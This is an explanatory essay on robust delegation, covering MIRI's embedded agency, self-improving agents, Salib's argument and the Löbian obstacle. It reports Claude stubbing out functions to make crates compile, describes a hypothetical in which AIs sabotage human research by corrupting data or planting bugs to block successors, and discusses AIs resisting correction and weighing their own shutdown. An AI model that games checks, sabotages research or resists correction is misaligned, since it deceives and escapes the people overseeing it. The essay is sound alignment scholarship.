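# Robust delegation: relying on a successor more capable than oneself

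## What it means to delegate to a more capable agent

Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can rely on a more capable agent to pursue the first agent's goals. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach goals, whether a person, a company or a computer program. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describe the problem in *Robust Delegation*, part of a series of essays on what they call embedded agency.

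Because the world is large, an agent may lack the knowledge or thinking ability that its goals require. It can make a tool, build another agent to act for it, or learn and grow until it can do the job itself. These options are worthwhile only if the result is more capable than the agent was at the start. But then the agent has to depend on something whose choices it cannot foresee and whose work it cannot fully check. The weaker party is the *initial agent* and the stronger one is the *successor*, even when the successor is the same agent at a later date.

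### Three cases

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code) that improves itself by rewriting its own program. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues regard such proofs as impossible in practice, so they instead test each new version on a set of programming tasks. The system discards any version that no longer compiles or can no longer edit code. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a standard test of software repair, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from better tools and working methods.

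An AI system may also build a different one. *Athanor* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 104 hours and no research advice to turn a small, raw language model into a useful general one. The model's score on a held-out set of tests rose from 9.2 to 48.2, slightly above the 47.9 scored by the version its vendor had trained. The paper calls this a weaker form of AI building stronger AI. The resulting model was still small, and the experiment did not require the agents to rely on anything more capable than themselves.

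Most familiar is the human who hands work to an AI. Jarred Sumner is the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had Claude translate 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. About 50 automated workflows did it in 11 days, and they left him with a proposed change of more than a million added lines and the question of how anyone reviews such a thing. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so his is not a disinterested account of what Claude can do. The question stands either way.)

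MIRI's essay names the problem in each of these cases. A human who builds an AI faces "the AI alignment problem", an agent that wants to trust its later selves faces "the tiling agents problem", and an AI that builds a more intelligent successor faces the problem of "stable self-improvement". The last label is confusing because most readers would expect it to mean an AI that alters itself.

Demski and Garrabrant also compare delegation to royal succession. A monarch can choose an heir and supervise the heir's education, but will not be there to object when the heir takes the throne and meets events nobody planned for. Organisations have the same problem over a longer period. A charity's founders write down its purpose, but forty years later the staff may be serving the wording or the budget and have lost sight of what the founders wanted. The comparison is loose, because an heir need not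 be cleverer than the monarch. But the monarch, like someone delegating to a more capable agent, is trying to settle now how somebody else will use their judgement later.

### Expected utility and the ordinary principal-agent problem

Much of the theory describes agents as maximisers of *expected utility*. A utility function U gives each possible outcome o a number for how good it is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes that action:

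EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The agent then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent can do a job itself, with a result worth 4, or hand it to a successor. A successor that pursues the agent's goals will produce a result worth 10, and one that does not will cause damage, for a result worth −20. If p is the probability that the successor does not pursue the agent's goals, delegation has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, which is more than 4 as long as p is below 0.2. It is hard for the agent to estimate p because it understands less than the successor it is assessing.

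Economists have long studied a milder version of this problem, called the *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as a shop owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ from the owner's and who sees things in the daily running of the shop that the owner does not. The usual remedies are pay that depends on results, monitoring, and the threat of dismissal. All of these depend on the owner being able to recognize a good result and the manager being unable to outwit the owner.

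*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper version of the series, calls robust delegation a special type of principal-agent problem. Employers have to take people as they find them and use pay to make up for the difference in interests. The initial agent, by contrast, decides exactly what its successor will be, including what it will want. In that sense it has all the power, but in another sense the successor does, because it is far more intelligent. This description suits an AI developer better than an AI's users. Sumner could decide only whether to rely on the model Anthropic gave him, and for what.

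### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

Textbook theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands apart from the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game and nothing in it can change him.

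The mathematical counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives a program q of length ℓ(q) the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler environments count for more. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average reward across all these environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

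Emmy, the second character, is an *embedded agent*, meaning that she lives inside the world she is trying to change. Unlike Alexei, she may need something more capable than she is now, because she is smaller than her world and cannot store an accurate model of it. She can also make it, which Alexei cannot, because she consists of the same kind of parts as everything else. She can take herself apart and rebuild, or use other materials.

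Alexei also has the advantage of knowing how any given game would respond to any series of button presses, even if he is unsure which game he is playing, because the response follows from the rules. An agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is *logically omniscient*. A logically omniscient chess player who had read the rules would know the best move in every position. Real players know the rules but not all of their consequences, so they can still choose bad moves and lose.

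Standard decision theory assumes that agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every consequence of their beliefs. This simplification is harmless for most purposes, but it rules out the problem that robust delegation is about, which is relying on a successor that reasons better than oneself. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, if an agent is logically omniscient, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing the particular plan its future self will follow. Such an agent could still benefit from a successor with better information or greater physical abilities, but not from one that only reasons better.

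### Two difficulties

MIRI's essay traces the problem to two difficulties, one of which is that the initial agent may be unable to state its goals exactly. People do not fully understand themselves or what they want, and an AI system may not either. An agent that cannot state its goals exactly has no obvious way to guarantee that a successor will pursue them.

Sumner met a mild form of this problem. At one stage he wanted all the "crates", the units into which Rust programmers divide their code, to compile, meaning that they would pass the checks needed to turn source text into a runnable program. Claude stubbed out the functions that had errors, replacing their code with empty placeholders. The crates would then have compiled, but the software would not have worked. Sumner reports that one change to the prompt and a few hours fixed this. He could correct the instruction because he knew what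 he wanted and could see that he was not getting it. The initial agent in the essay may have no better version of its goal in mind to fall back on. A more capable successor also makes a small misstatement more harmful, since hard pursuit of a slightly wrong target tends to lead away from the real goal, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

The other difficulty is that the successor must have some freedom. If the initial agent had to understand and approve every step, its own limits would still constrain the work. So the successor has to be able to learn things that the initial agent does not know and use skills that it does not have. At the busiest point of the Bun translation, Claude was writing about 1,300 lines of code a minute, faster than any human can read. Sumner relied on other copies of Claude, whose only job was to find faults in each change, and on Bun's existing tests, which contain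 a million separate checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in. The tests existed before the translation and he had independent reasons to trust them, but much delegated work has no such measure of success.

The initial agent could manage either difficulty alone. If it could state its goal exactly, it would have less to fear from a successor that acts on its own, though it would still have to make sure that the successor pursued the goal as stated. A vague goal would do little harm if the initial agent could review each proposed action and refuse the bad ones. When it faces both difficulties, it has to give an instruction it knows to be imperfect to a successor that will act on it in situations the initial agent cannot judge.

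The successor also has a hard task, even if it means well. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine helping a toddler achieve its goals. The child may seem too irrational to have any goals, may want something that makes sense only under a mistaken idea of how the world works, or may appear to want almost anything, depending on how the adult asks. An adult who wants to help can still not know which of these apparent wishes to serve. The two authors therefore say the worry is only partly about malicious successors, since "we don't even know what it means not to be" malicious. In their view, a good formal account should handle a successor of any capability, including an agent that has become far more capable than its earlier self just by learning for many years.

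### Where the name comes from

Garrabrant used the name "robust delegation" in October 2017, in a short post called *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*. He noted there that he had originally called the same cluster of problems "subagent alignment". He defined it as how a limited agent might direct a more powerful one to do its bidding. The limited agent begins in control because it designs the other, he added, but does not easily stay in control. In most applications, he wrote, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI.

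The post itself, however, is about an agent and its own future. It discusses *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it made any observation. A logically omniscient agent can do this because its earliest self can draw up a complete plan, with a response to every possible observation, which its later selves follow without having to think. An agent that learns more logic over time cannot, because its earliest self is too small to hold a plan for everything it might later work out. It has to hand control to later selves that are more powerful than it is and that it does not understand. Garrabrant's term therefore covered, from the beginning, both humans delegating to machines and agents delegating to their own later selves.

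In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) listed robust delegation as one of four categories into which Garrabrant divided its theoretical research. He and Demski later wrote an introduction to all four. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes the categories as aspects of the larger problem of embedded agency. The other three are decision theory (how an agent inside the world can choose between actions at all), embedded world-models (how it can model a world bigger than itself) and subsystem alignment (how it can keep its own parts from working against it).

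The series first came out in 2018 with a less detailed account of delegation. According to *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”*, a later revision added the explicit description of the three cases, the comparison with royal succession and the statement of the two difficulties. The reading list for MIRI's *Embedded Agency* dates that revision to August 2020.

The claim that these cases belong together predates the revision. In a comment under Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), Garrabrant wrote that for an embedded agent there is no difference between making a successor and preserving its own goals, because its future self is just another part of the environment. If he is right, an AI that improves itself, an AI that builds another AI, and a human who hands work to an AI all face the same problem.

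## The argument that the three cases are one problem

In a comment on MIRI's essay, Garrabrant responded to a doubt about whether delegation belongs in a series on embedded agency. Any agent that lasts has to keep pursuing its goals while it learns and changes, and he thought this was the same task as choosing a successor. Of the various forms of the problem, he wrote that "the view in which these are different at all is a dualistic view". The earlier essays in the series are about making decisions and modelling the world, which every agent has to do. He conceded that if delegation is seen only as choosing a successor, which a few agents might do once, it is a bit of a stretch to call it a fundamental part of agency.

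Demski and Garrabrant call agents such as Alexei and AIXI *dualistic* because they stand outside their environment. That separation makes keeping their own goals quite different from putting goals into a machine. Emmy is part of her environment, so her future self and any machine she builds will both be arrangements of matter that her present actions help to shape.

Garrabrant also thought the cases feel so different to people because humans find it much easier to change themselves over time than to make a clone and change the clone. He regarded this as an accident of human biology. It does not hold for computer programs, which are as easy to copy as to edit.

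In steps, the argument is this:

1. An embedded agent's later self is a part of the world that the agent influences.
2. Keeping one's goals and building another agent that has them are therefore the same kind of act. Either way, the agent arranges some part of the world so that it will pursue those goals.
3. In every case the result is more capable than its maker, so the maker cannot vet it by predicting what it will do.
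4. So a full theory of one case is a theory of all three.

Demski and Garrabrant do not set the argument out like this, and the last step goes further than they do. On a *weak reading*, the three cases share a core difficulty, and progress on one will probably teach us something about the others. On a *strong reading*, a solution to one case solves the rest. A researcher who finds out how an AI can safely rewrite itself would then also have solved the case of a human with an AI assistant. If only the weak reading is right, she would still have to work out how much of her answer applies to that case.

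Their text fits the weak reading better. They describe an AI building a more intelligent successor as a harder version of trusting one's future selves, which implies that an answer to the easier version might not be enough. They also write that an agent faces *value loading*, the problem of getting the right goals into another agent, "more directly" when it constructs that agent than when it delegates to its future self. One approach they discuss is to make the original agent more capable while keeping its values, instead of building a successor from scratch and loading values into it. This approach would have no advantage if the two tasks were equally hard.

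### Testing the premises

The claim that an agent's later self is part of the world is hard to dispute. An agent made of ordinary matter can damage its own memory or train itself into new habits by the same physical means it uses on anything else.

More depends on what "the same kind of act" means. A note to oneself and a note to a stranger are the same kind of act in that both are marks on paper that somebody will have to interpret later. But the note to oneself is much easier to write, because its reader already shares most of what the writer knows. It can say "the usual place" where a note to a stranger would have to give an address. An embedded agent still has this advantage when it writes to its later self, but the advantage comes from how alike the two are, and a later self that has changed a great deal may no longer know where the usual place was.

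The premise about prediction is sound but limited. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its makers knew it would try to win but could not predict its moves, because anyone who could would have been as good at chess as the machine. They could still judge its play by the result, since anybody who knows the rules can see who has won. Being unable to predict a successor is dangerous when the initial agent also cannot tell whether a result is good, or can tell only after the harm is done. Otherwise it can inspect the successor's design, test its work or try to prove something about it, though these options are not equally available in the three cases.

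The remaining step is the inference that a single theory can cover all three cases. A theory carries over from one case to another only if it makes no use of features that the other case lacks. If a theorem requires the initial agent to have its goal in exact written form, a human cannot use it to work out how to write hers. Carrying a theory over from humans to AIs looks more promising, because a method that works for an agent unable to state its goals should also work for one that can. Even so, a method for humans might depend on something that an AI lacks, such as the legal right to switch the successor off. The tiling theorems start from AI systems that reason about their own successors, so they have to carry over in the less promising direction, from AIs to humans.

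### Where the cases differ

The table lists the main differences between the cases, each with the reply open to someone who thinks they are one problem. A system's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. In a modern AI, they largely determine what the system does, as a programmer's instructions would in ordinary software.

| Difference | AI improving itself | AI building a new AI | Human delegating to AI | Defender's reply |
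|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to source code | Can in principle read its own code and parameters | Can read everything it writes for the new system | Developers can read the AI's code and parameters; most users cannot | Reading a system is not the same as understanding it |
| Access to one's own goals | Good if the goals are explicit code, poor if training produced them | The same | Poor: people often learn what they want by seeing what they get | No embedded agent is sure of complete self-knowledge |
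| Copying or describing the goal | Can leave the goal as it is | Can copy an explicit goal | Has to describe the goal or let the AI infer it | A more capable agent still has to interpret whatever it receives |
| Errors shared with the successor | The later self inherits mistakes and blind spots | The new system inherits whatever the old one copies into it | Human and AI tend to make different mistakes | Either way, the initial agent relies on reasoning it cannot follow |
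| Design or training | Can edit its code or undergo more training | Can use either method | Developers mostly train; users take what developers offer | Both methods shape a part of the world |
| Gradual or sudden change | Often many small steps | Can be one large step | New models arrive in jumps | Small steps add up |
| Chances to test and correct | After a change, the changed system does the checking | The old system can test the new one before handing over | People can test, monitor and withdraw the AI while they keep control | Tests do not reach what the tester cannot judge |
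| Whose interests are at stake | The AI's own goals | The old AI's goals, and the people who rely on it | Human interests | A theory can take the initial agent's goals as given |

Some of these replies are good, such as the reply that gradual change offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose that each change an AI makes to itself has a 1% chance of altering its goals, and that it never notices when this happens. After 100 changes, the chance that it still has its original goals is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) similarly finds that if an agent is imperfect at choosing the best action, its alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. Limited knowledge does not have this effect. An AI that modifies itself cautiously can therefore end up with goals as different from its original ones as those of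 an entirely new AI built in a single step.

The strength of the reply about testing depends on how much more capable the successor is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) compares humans supervising a vastly more capable AI to a dog whose owner asks it whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a useful preference between dinner and the park, but not about the move, which it will hardly understand even afterwards. With a successor that far ahead, being able to test and correct it helps the human little, and the human is no better off than an AI checking its own rewrite. Testing helps a great deal with a coding assistant whose work has to pass existing tests, as Claude's did in the Bun translation. The difference between a human checking an AI and an AI checking its own rewrite is therefore real today, but it would shrink as the gap in ability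 widened.

The reply about interests is the weakest, although a theory can take the initial agent's goals as given, whatever they are. For an AI that improves itself, success means that its goals survive. The people who built it want that only if they gave it the right goals, and otherwise they want to be able to change them. A perfect method for keeping the AI's goals fixed would therefore solve the AI's problem but could make the humans' problem worse. Demski and Garrabrant list this problem among the open problems of robust delegation under the name *corrigibility*, which means that a successor accepts correction even though its goals give it a reason to resist.

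### One goal that can be copied and one that cannot be written down

Suppose an AI runs a reforestation programme. Its utility function U is a short piece of code that takes a description of the world and returns the number of trees that will be alive on a plain in fifty years. The woman who owns the plain wants it to be a good place again, but cannot say much more than that. Both intend to hand over to a more capable successor.

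The AI copies U into its successor character by character. This solves much of the problem but not all of it, because U works on descriptions of the world, and the successor will describe the world differently. For example, it may have found a better way of classifying plants, in which nothing corresponds exactly to "tree", leaving it unclear what U means when it refers to trees. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *ontological crisis* for an agent's discovery that it has specified its goal in terms that do not match how the world really is.

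Copying a goal exactly can also change its meaning. If U counts only trees planted by "this system", the phrase refers to the old AI in the original and to the new AI in the copy. The successor gains nothing from its predecessor's trees and may clear them to make room for its own. To preserve the meaning, the old AI would have to change the text. Even if both systems interpret the goal the same way, the old AI still has to trust the new one to reason well about how to achieve it.

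The landowner has all of these difficulties and an earlier one, which is that she may not know what she wants. She might ask for native trees, see the first plantation and realise that she had cared about the birds, or about the view from the house. The successor has to work out what she wants from requests that she will later take back, and she may not have a settled preference for it to discover. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions. The AI in this example doesn't have this problem with its successor, at least at first, because it already has its instruction.

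Suppose the AI has a complete solution, which lets it prove that a successor will keep U, apply U to the same trees and reason soundly about them. If the landowner uses the same proof, she learns how to hold a successor to a written goal, but she still has to write the goal. The later problem of giving a successor a pointer to her values is meant to address this. If she writes "native trees", the method will keep the successor planting them after she has changed her mind. The AI and the landowner both have to worry about shifting concepts and about reasoning they cannot follow, so the example is compatible with the weak reading, but it rules out the strong one.

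A defender of the strong reading can object that the example is contrived, because a realistic embedded agent is a collection of parts and may have no clearly defined function U to copy. MIRI's essay attributes incomplete self-understanding to both humans and AI agents. Without such a function, the AI is in much the same position as the landowner.

This is a good objection, but it relies on an assumption that is not in the premises. An agent can be part of the world, and smaller than it, and still keep its utility function in a text file. Whether the three cases are one problem depends on whether AI systems can read their own goals, which depends on how engineers build them and does not follow from embeddedness.

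Another reason to keep the cases apart appears only when they occur in sequence, with humans building an AI, that AI building another, and so on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines guarantees that the United States might give about what its AI systems will refuse to do. A guarantee about one system means little if that system can help build a successor without it. The paper considers a rule under which each system refuses to help create a successor unless the successor will carry the guarantee too. It also notes that the rule would suppress people's ability to modify an AI's goals, which many researchers think is needed to prevent accidents, and that the same technique could lock in bad principles.

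The rule has the form of a proof by induction, which needs a first case and a step from each case to the next. Here the first case is the humans' work on the first AI, and the step is an AI passing its goals to its successor. A flawless step would carry the first AI's goals, including any mistakes in them, through every later generation. Conitzer makes a similar point about proposals to let AI take over alignment research. He argues that if people hand over all of it, creating the AI that does the research is the last alignment work humans do, and he doubts that they can do it well.

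### Salib's argument that AI will not want to improve itself

If an AI faces the same problem with its successors as humans face with AI, it has the same reason to fear them. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, builds on this idea in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act and makes no claim about its inner life. The economist Joshua Gans had argued something similar, but his model assumed that an AI could never solve alignment and could improve itself only by building narrower systems for gaining power. Salib tries to make his case without those assumptions.

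Salib starts with an AI that makes paper clips and is considering whether to build a better AI. It can copy its *objective function*, the formula that scored its behaviour in training, into the new system. If the formula gives each system credit only for its own paper clips, the new system is a rival. So the AI might instead arrange for both systems to share a single formula, stored in one place and producing one score. It could do this by building a second system or by retraining itself. Salib treats these options alike. If the result would not share the AI's goals, the AI should neither create it nor become it. He sets aside whether the changed system would still be the same individual, since the argument depends only on whether the goals survive. This reasoning applies the second premise of the unity argument.

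Even a shared formula is not enough, because a trained AI may not pursue it. Training rewards any behaviour that accompanies the intended goal, and the AI can come to value that behaviour for its own sake. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest.

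In the same way, the paper-clip AI might have come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same formula could discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would be an improvement by the formula's standard but a disaster by the first AI's, since it would take metal away from bending. The first AI can't just copy what it actually values into the successor, because training has spread those goals across billions of parameters, which it may be no better at interpreting than humans are.

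This is the best support in Salib's paper for treating the cases together. It uses evidence about how machine learning works to remove the advantage that the reforestation AI had over the landowner. Salib acknowledges that the point about scattered goals applies to current methods, not to every possible AI.

He then asks when an AI would act on the danger. That depends on the order in which AI systems become able to improve themselves, recognise the risk of doing so, and align what they make. Salib expects recognition of the risk to come first, because any AI that understands enough to improve itself deliberately must already understand that a changed system could have different goals. He expects alignment to come last, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at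 roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The systems might cooperate to stop humans from building better ones, for example by corrupting research data or planting bugs.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It adds that one of them might find a way to build a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. Such an AI would have the advantage that Salib argues AI systems lack.

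Another objection is that many improvements do not change an AI's goals. An AI can get faster hardware or, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, better tools without any retraining. Salib grants that better hardware is comparatively safe, though he thinks a large enough increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. He doubts that running many copies is safe, since a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" would make the copies compete with each other. But an AI needs only enough safe improvements to become much more capable, and Salib does not show that these would run out early.

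An AI could also proceed in small steps, keep a backup and restore it if its goals began to drift. Salib, writing on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, answers that a system whose goals had changed would not want to go back. His answer works for an AI that edits itself and then has to decide whether to undo the edit. It works less well for an AI that builds a separate successor and tests it while staying in charge. Salib's argument treats the two cases alike, but the difference matters a good deal here. The original AI keeps its advantage only as long as it can contain the successor, and a successor capable enough to be worth building may behave well only until the tests are over.

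An AI that fears a bad successor may also have reason to fear the alternative. In the earlier example of expected utility, delegating was worth 10 − 30p, where p is the probability that the successor has the wrong goals, and it was better than doing the job alone only if p was below 0.2. If an AI instead expects its developers to switch it off before it achieves anything, the alternative is worth 0, and it should delegate at any p below one third. If it expects them to replace it with a system that will do as much damage as a bad successor would, the alternative is worth −20, and it should delegate at any p below 1. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models when they have better ones, but he treats this as a further reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. It is at least as good a reason for them to accept a risky improvement.

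In practice, people have made this decision so far. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI systems to become able to design, build and train more capable ones in the near future, as Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In a small version of this, Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and the AI did both without further guidance. The resulting model posed no threat because it was far weaker than the AI that made it. This does not refute Salib's argument, which covers only systems that weigh improvement against their own goals, not tools that people use to improve AI. But it narrows the range of cases his prediction applies to, and the plateau will not arrive if capable systems simply do as developers ask.

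The most serious weakness is in the case where AI systems learn early how to align their successors. Salib thinks this would be good news, because it would mean that alignment is easy and that humans are about to solve it too. That follows only if the AI's problem and the humans' problem are the same in the strong sense. An AI with a simple goal written in explicit code might learn to pass that goal on reliably while people still couldn't say what they wanted. It would then have no reason to avoid building a more capable successor, and the goal it preserved might not be one that humans would have chosen.

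## Trusting a successor without predicting it: Vingean reflection and proof

An AI that could copy its goal perfectly would still need some reason to think that its successor will pursue that goal competently. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether a mathematical proof could provide that reason. A set of properties *tiles*, like a repeating floor pattern, if an agent that has them has no motive to remove them from its later selves or successors. The Löbian obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, published in 1955, and much of the later work on proof-based agents consists of attempts to get around it.

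### The driver and the chess player

A driver who is about to visit a strange city plans her route before she leaves. She does not plan when to brake or which lane to take, because she expects to deal with those things when she comes to them. MIRI uses a similar example to introduce *Vingean reflection*, which means having good reason to trust that a future self will apply its intelligence to one's goals, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. (The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can foresee in detail what minds much greater than ours would do.)

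A chess player who enters a much stronger program in a tournament is a closer example of robust delegation than the driver, whose later self is no cleverer than she is. The player expects the program to win without knowing what its tenth move will be. She may have seen it win before, but a successor that does not exist yet has no record, so confidence in it has to come from knowing how it works. Deep Blue's programmers had some confidence of this kind. According to the LessWrong article *Vingean reflection*, they reasoned about how the machine searched through possible games and reached an abstract but well-justified belief that it was trying to win and going about it effectively.

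The programmers believed something like "whatever move Deep Blue makes, it will have a good reason for making it", rather than that it would move a certain knight. The theory of tiling agents turns this logical form into a rule that the initial agent may refer to its successor's actions only inside phrases such as "for every action the successor takes", and never one by one.

Standard decision theory cannot represent this kind of belief because it assumes logical omniscience. If the chess player were logically omniscient, she would know the best move in every position. If she were also certain that the program always finds the best move, then in a position where that move is to sacrifice a rook, she would assign probability 1 to the program sacrificing the rook. She could not trust the program in this way without also being able to predict its moves. A theory of Vingean reflection therefore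 needs an agent that works out the consequences of its beliefs gradually, and an agent that searches for proofs is one of the simplest to describe precisely.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Let T be a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, with proofs that a computer can check. T includes the standard axioms of arithmetic, called *Peano arithmetic* or PA, which are enough to describe computer programs and what they do. The agent's goal is a statement in the language of T, and Safe(a) is the claim that action a serves that goal. The agent takes action a only after it finds a proof of Safe(a) in T.

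Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, divides an agent of this type into two parts. A *suggester* searches for an action together with a proof, and a *verifier* carries out the action only if the proof is valid. If the suggester finds nothing, the agent follows a default policy. This design allows a successor to be more capable than its maker, with a suggester that is far more ingenious and works in ways the maker does not understand, because the verifier checks each suggestion before the agent acts on it.

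Proof is a much higher standard than anyone applies to a human assistant. It is attractive because an AI might rewrite itself many times, and small risks of losing its goals would add up. A valid proof can cover every rewrite of a certain kind at once. But the proof depends on its axioms, and if they describe the hardware wrongly, the machine may still fail.

Now suppose that one of the agent's possible actions is to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can read the successor's verifier and prove that the successor will never act without a proof of safety in T. But that isn't enough for the agent to approve the successor, even though the agent itself relies on proofs in T, because a theorem limits what T can prove about its own proofs.

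### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". Anyone who relies on T would presumably accept □φ → φ for every statement φ: if T proves it, then it is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that T itself can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can also prove a version of the theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. When φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

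The proof depends on a sentence ψ that refers to itself. It states: "If T proves this sentence, then φ." Gödel's methods for coding sentences as numbers make it possible to write such a sentence in any theory that includes arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the argument in twelve lines. A slightly shorter version begins by assuming that T proves □φ → φ. T can then prove each of the following:

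1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), because that is how ψ was built.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). If T proves ψ, it also proves what ψ is equivalent to.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). If T proves an implication and its first half, it proves the second half.
4. □ψ → □□ψ. If a proof exists, T can prove that it exists by going through it.
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. ψ, because line 6 is what ψ states.
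8. □ψ, because lines 1 to 7 amount to a proof of ψ.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

It makes no difference what φ is about. It can be a statement about numbers or a statement that some action is safe.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the parent, the agent that wants to build a successor, knows how the successor decides but not what it will decide. Does(b) means "the successor takes action b".

1. The successor acts only on proofs of safety, so Does(b) → □Safe(b) for every b. The parent can prove this from the successor's code.
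2. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that everything it does will be safe, so it needs Does(b) → Safe(b) for every b.
3. The missing step from line 1 to line 2 is □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if T proves Safe(b).
5. So the parent can approve the successor by this route only if T already proves that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

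A verifier that used such a theory would approve everything. The parent could avoid line 3 by proving, for each of the successor's possible actions, that it is safe or that the successor will never take it. But then the parent would be doing the thinking that delegation is supposed to spare it.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) shows that the difficulty arises even when the helper only proves theorems. In one example, a machine may perform some action once it has proved a statement A. It builds an assistant to look for a proof, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but it has learned only that A is provable in T (□A), and it needs to prove A before it may act. It therefore has to obtain the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the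 proof will pass. The same restriction applies when the machine works out for itself that a proof exists. It might have a short argument that A is provable when the proof itself is too long for any computer to write out, and it would still not be allowed to act.

### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent the missing assumption, that whatever its later selves conclude is true, is an obvious response but creates a different problem.

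Imagine an agent whose goal is to press a button on some day, no matter which. Each day it presses the button unless it can prove that it will do so later. On Monday it reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have proved that it will press it on a later day. It trusts its own proofs, so it concludes that it will press the button after today in either case, and it leaves the button alone. The same argument works on Tuesday and on every day after that, so the agent never presses the button.

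The agent goes wrong because each day's conclusion relies on the next day's conclusion, and none of them relies on an actual press of the button. This happens even though the agent doesn't dislike the task and its goal never changes. No single day exposes the error, since there is always another day on which the agent might still act. MIRI says that agents that trust their later selves without reason tend to be consistent but *unsound*, meaning they may never contradict themselves but do believe false things.

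A deadline removes the paradox. If the agent has until Friday to press the button, then on Friday it can't leave the job to a later self and must press it. The agent can predict this on Thursday, so it has good reason to trust its Friday self.

### Weaker and weaker successors

The simplest way around the obstacle uses the same principle as the deadline. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ with extra axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem prevents a theory from proving its own soundness, but not from proving the soundness of a weaker theory. A parent that uses T₅ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on down to T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor to take over the button.

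Each agent must therefore reason in a weaker theory than its maker, even though the purpose of delegating was to get something more capable. This has little practical effect on most tasks. T₄ contains all the same ordinary arithmetic as T₅, so a successor that uses it can plan a forest or design an engine about as well. The main difference is that T₄ allows one fewer generation of delegation. But the chain still ends, and starting from T₁₀₀₀ only makes it longer, which is a serious defect for an AI that expects to rewrite itself indefinitely.

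Soares works out what a parent must prove to take one step along such a chain. The parent must show that the successor follows its default policy unless it has a proof that another action is better, and that this default is at least as good as the parent's own. The parent's theory must prove that the successor's theory is sound. Finally, the parent must show that its action will install the successor it intends.

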